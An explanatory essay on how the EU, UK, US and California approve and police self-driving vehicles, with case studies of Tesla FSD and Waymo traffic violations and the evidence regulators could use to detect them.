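Some provisions require more caution than RSS. The vehicle must reduce risk before a situation becomes critical, including near pedestrians in plain view, whereas RSS lets it drive at normal speed past a pedestrian waiting at a red light. If harm to people is unavoidable, the system must not weigh them by personal characteristics or prioritize its passengers over people outside the vehicle. An auditor can look for such a preference in written rules by reading them, but would have to test a learned reward, for example by changing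 a simulated person's apparent age and checking whether the score changes.

The maker must show that the vehicle is no riskier than a manually driven one, both overall and in each type of scenario that matters for safety. The maker chooses its own acceptance criteria, taking into account any available data on accidents and on careful, competent driving. The approval authority spot-checks the safety argument and has a technical service perform or witness tests. The authority must test selected functions on a track and check the vehicle's behaviour in real traffic, including whether it obeys traffic rules. Simulation can extend the prescribed physical tests but cannot replace them.

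The maker must also outline the software's architecture, describe its decision-making and show how it arrived at the system's logic. Its safety analysis stays open to inspection after approval. These provisions do not mention rewards, preference labels or rulebooks. An authority could argue that a training reward is part of how the maker arrived at the logic, but the maker might describe its method instead of providing a reward model that the authority can run.

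The data recorder that the regulation requires would not show how often a vehicle breaks the law. It covers 17 kinds of event, such as a detected collision or the start of an emergency manoeuvre, but not traffic violations. Deliberately crossing a lane line is on the list, but the vehicle has to keep that record only if a collision, an emergency manoeuvre or a similar event follows within 30 seconds, so uneventful crossings need not appear in the data.

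The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), an amendment, adds requirements for automated valet parking as part of lifting a limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year. It also describes a test of whether a vehicle gives way, which is hard to write as a formula. Someone drives another vehicle past just as the parked one would pull out, and the approval authority sets the pass criteria. This is practical in a car park, where speeds stay below 30 km/h and there are few kinds of encounter, but a city would need far more staged scenes.

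### Britain's self-driving test

Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) explains that the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a vehicle to be capable of travelling autonomously, safely and legally. The Act defines "safely" as travelling to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" as travelling with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The definition of "legally" allows for occasional violations, which the EU's wording does not. A regulator could turn it into a limit on violations per mile and test it with driving logs, but the Act gives no number.

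The government must also publish a statement of safety principles, which must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads overall. "Careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for human drivers, according to *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. British courts therefore know how to apply it to a person, but applying it to software before an accident is a different task.

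The UK government opened a consultation on the draft principles on 17 June 2026 with *Automated vehicles* (2026). The consultation covers ten principles and closes on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* lists the principles' five themes as vehicle control, hazard anticipation and reaction, obeying traffic rules, interaction with other road users, and adapting to road conditions. An engineer could write formulas for parts of the traffic-rules theme, but interaction with other road users is closer to what raters judge.

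The Secretary of State will decide whether a vehicle passes, with particular regard to these principles. The Act does not itself require a safety case or require companies to hand over a reward or rule set. It does let the government demand information from the company responsible for an authorised vehicle, which might include the reward or rule set.

### Federal and Californian rules

The United States has no comparable federal approval process. In May 2026 Inside Global Tech reported that no federal safety rule for automated driving systems was in force. Makers certify their own vehicles against general safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects and seek a recall once the vehicles are on the road. Federal law therefore requires no test of whether the vehicles obey traffic law, no comparison with a careful driver and no safety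 case before they are sold.

The UN template could change that. In its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), NHTSA asked the public to comment on the draft. Countries that signed the underlying agreement are expected to begin adopting all or part of the template, or to explain in writing why they cannot. In October, NHTSA sent the UN group a paper listing possible chapters on safety cases, obeying the laws of several jurisdictions, and interacting with emergency crews (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

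States regulate driving on their own roads. California requires permits for testing and for commercial service. Under its long-standing rules for commercial service, a company certifies that its system is designed to obey traffic law, except where breaking the law would make people safer. That exception would not cover CROSS if it only saved time. The company also does its own testing and certifies that, based on the results, it is satisfied that the vehicles are safe. These certifications do not require it to submit a reward or a rule set.

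In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo robotaxi after an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket because it had no driver. Since July 2026, a state law has let officers send the company a notice of noncompliance in such cases. Robotaxis could already get parking tickets, which go to the vehicle's owner.

### Rolling stops: a written setting

In early 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars because test versions of Full Self-Driving (FSD), a system that drives under a person's supervision, had a feature that let cars roll through all-way stop signs at up to 5.6 mph (2.5 m/s). According to Tesla's recall report, the car had to approach slowly and detect no relevant moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Visibility also had to be good, and every road into the junction needed a speed limit of 30 mph or less. Tesla switched the feature off with a software update.

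The behaviour was a written setting with explicit thresholds. Many people drive this way at an empty junction, so raters might have approved of it, but the law requires a stop. Anyone who read the settings, or tested the feature once at an empty junction, would have found the violation.

Engineers can easily identify and report a cause they wrote down themselves, so written settings are probably over-represented among the known causes. This case therefore does not show that written rules cause more violations than learned rewards.

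### Red lights and wrong-way driving

In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.88 million Teslas with FSD. Its opening document, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), lists 58 reports, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries and no deaths. In six of the crashes, a car entered a junction on a red light and hit other vehicles. Other reports describe cars that entered the opposing lane, crossed double yellow lines or went straight on from a turn-only lane. Drivers remain legally responsible when they use FSD, so NHTSA is also examining whether they had enough warning and time to intervene.

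The document gives no cause. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and Tesla has since taken action there. A fault tied to one place could come from the map, a signal that the cameras misread at that angle, or a network that learned the wrong response to that layout.

At least some of the cars had stopped completely before driving into the junction. Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), a Chinese article on the investigation, states that investigators took this as a sign of faulty decision-making, not a failure to recognise the light. NHTSA does not draw that conclusion in its opening document, and the inference is weak because a car can stop correctly and then misread the light a few seconds later, or respond to a green light meant for another lane.

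NHTSA has asked for the data that could settle the question. Its letter to Tesla of 3 December 2025, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), requires a timeline for each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline must show how the system classified signals and markings, whether it was right, whether this conflicted with the map, and what driving it planned. For a car that enters on red, those records would narrow the cause down:

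| What the system perceived | What the map contained | Likely source of the error |
|---|---|---|
| A green light for its own lane | Correct information | Perception |
| A red light, but matched to another lane | The wrong lane for that signal | Map |
| A red light for its own lane | Correct information | Planning |

Even with the information in the last row, investigators could not tell a written rule from learned behaviour without knowing how Tesla trained the planner and which fixed checks it applies. NHTSA also asked Tesla to explain how the system works and to describe the measures and criteria in its own tests, and the answers could reveal some of this. However, in a network that turns camera images directly into driving, the signal shown on the screen may come from a separate output and may not have determined the plan.

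By the time of that letter, the count had reached 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports. These 80 reports can't be used to calculate a violation rate, because drivers probably don't report most violations that end without a crash. NHTSA asked for the miles driven with FSD engaged, but dividing the number of reports by those miles would only show how often violations are reported.

Tesla's answers were originally due on 19 January 2026. The company obtained an extension to 23 February for some of them because it still had 8,313 records to review by hand (Tesla, 2026). According to Sina, as of 2 September the case was still a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, and there had been no recall.

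Sina also covers a separate NHTSA investigation that is more clearly about perception: whether Tesla's software detects in time that glare, fog or dust has impaired the cameras. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the next stage, covering about 3.2 million cars. Changing the driving reward would not fix such a fault, because the planner would still be acting on unreliable information about the road.

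A Tesla Model 3 ran a stop sign in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and killed an 82-year-old man. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, reports that Tesla's own data confirm that driver assistance was engaged. That does not establish whether the system failed to detect the sign, detected it and continued, or responded to something the driver did. The rolling-stop setting is an unlikely explanation, because Tesla had disabled it years earlier.

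Court verdicts do not settle the technical cause either, because a jury can decide who is liable without finding which part of the software failed. In August 2025, for example, a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a crash in which a car using Autopilot, the company's older assistance system, ran a stop sign.

### Waymo and school buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo robotaxi drove around a stopped bus in Atlanta while children were getting off. By late November the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo vehicles in the school year, at least five of them after Waymo had changed its software. In December Waymo issued a software recall covering 3,067 vehicles.

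The recall attributes the fault to the software but does not establish whether the cause was a written rule, learned behaviour or perception. For example, the robotaxi might have failed to detect the stop arm, or detected it and still rated passing as acceptable.

Both learned rewards and hand-written rules could lead a car to pass a stopped school bus when it shouldn't. Passing a stopped vehicle is usually sensible, so a reward fitted to human judgements about delivery vans might also favour passing a school bus, unless the raters had seen enough school buses. A written exception for passing stationary vehicles would also allow it if the author forgot to exclude school buses. Waymo has published nothing showing that either happened.

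### Parking tickets in San Francisco

Waymo received 589 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2024 and 8,309 between January 2025 and 17 July 2026, according to *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026). The rate rose from about 11 a day in 2025 to 21 a day in 2026. The fleet was also growing, so the rise does not show that each vehicle parked worse. The most common violation was stopping in a transit zone, which accounted for 2,038 tickets. Others included blocking traffic or a bicycle lane.

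Herger argues that the robotaxis are mostly picking up or dropping off passengers, and that legal kerb space near the requested address is often impossible to find. This is plausible in a crowded city, and three locations account for about 15% of the tickets. But it doesn't explain how the software decides to stop illegally, which has not been disclosed. The kerb rules may be missing from the map, or the system may break them to save the passenger a walk. The component that assigns pick-up points may also be separate from the planner that chooses trajectories.

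Officials have responded with fines totaling $957,008, or about $115 per ticket. A fine acts like a finite penalty in a reward function. If an illegal stop is worth more than $115 to a company, the fine alone gives it no financial reason to change. To end these stops, a city would have to raise the fines, provide more loading space or make compliance a condition of the permit.

### Robotaxis and emergency crews

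Two states tightened their rules in 2026 after robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews. Texas will require licences and emergency response plans and will oversee fleets more closely (EMS1, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*, 2026). California will penalise companies whose vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, 2026). A regulator can enforce a time limit like this without knowing how the vehicle chose its trajectory, but half an hour is a very long delay for an ambulance crew, so the limit covers only the worst cases.

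The blocking incidents have no single published cause. Some may result from a written safety rule. EU law, for instance, requires a vehicle to stop in the safest possible place when it reaches the limits of the conditions it was designed for. It may move again only after its own checks or a human operator confirm that the problem has gone. A vehicle following such a rule can end up blocking a fire engine. In other cases, the vehicle might equally have failed to recognise the scene or interpret a firefighter's gestures.

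During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis stopped at dark traffic lights and held up traffic. Waymo said the cars treat dark lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation, and that the power cut caused a surge in these requests. The delay therefore came at least partly from a procedure Waymo had designed, which worked when requests were rare.

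### What earlier evidence could have shown

Even under a strict approval regime, regulators would not necessarily have examined Tesla's FSD. The UN texts cover only systems that can do all the driving in their intended conditions, and the EU regulation covers only fully automated vehicles. FSD needs constant supervision, so it falls under separate rules for driver assistance instead.

For systems within their scope, the value of each kind of evidence depends on the fault:

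| Behaviour | Evidence that could reveal it before launch | How it could still be missed |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling stops | The written settings, or one staged stop at an empty junction | Testers use only busy junctions |
| Driving on red | Simulated and real drives through many signals | The fault appears at only a few junctions |
| Passing school buses | Staged stops with flashing lights and a stop arm | The bus stands at an angle or distance not tested |
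| Illegal stopping | A comparison of planned pick-up points with kerb rules | The test map is more accurate than the one in service |
| Blocking crews | Exercises with fire and ambulance services | Many vehicles need remote help at once |

Random testing is particularly poor at finding faults that occur only in particular places. Suppose one junction in 10,000 makes a vehicle run a red light every time. A test at 300 randomly chosen junctions has only a 3% chance of including one, since 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.03. The vehicle would probably pass, although people who live near one of those junctions would encounter the fault every day. A search in simulation might find the fault sooner, but only if the simulator reproduced whatever was unusual about that junction.

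With access to the reward or rule set, regulators could have spotted the rolling stop at once, but access would have helped less with the school buses. They could have checked whether the written rules mentioned stop arms, or whether a reward model scored an illegal pass above waiting, but neither check would have shown whether the cameras had missed a stop arm.

Some of the most useful evidence after launch came from outside observers, who did not rely on the robotaxi's own perception. Cameras on Austin's school buses recorded the illegal passes, and parking officers wrote the tickets. The cameras also showed that illegal passes continued after a software change, which a regulator relying on the company's description of the repair would not have known.
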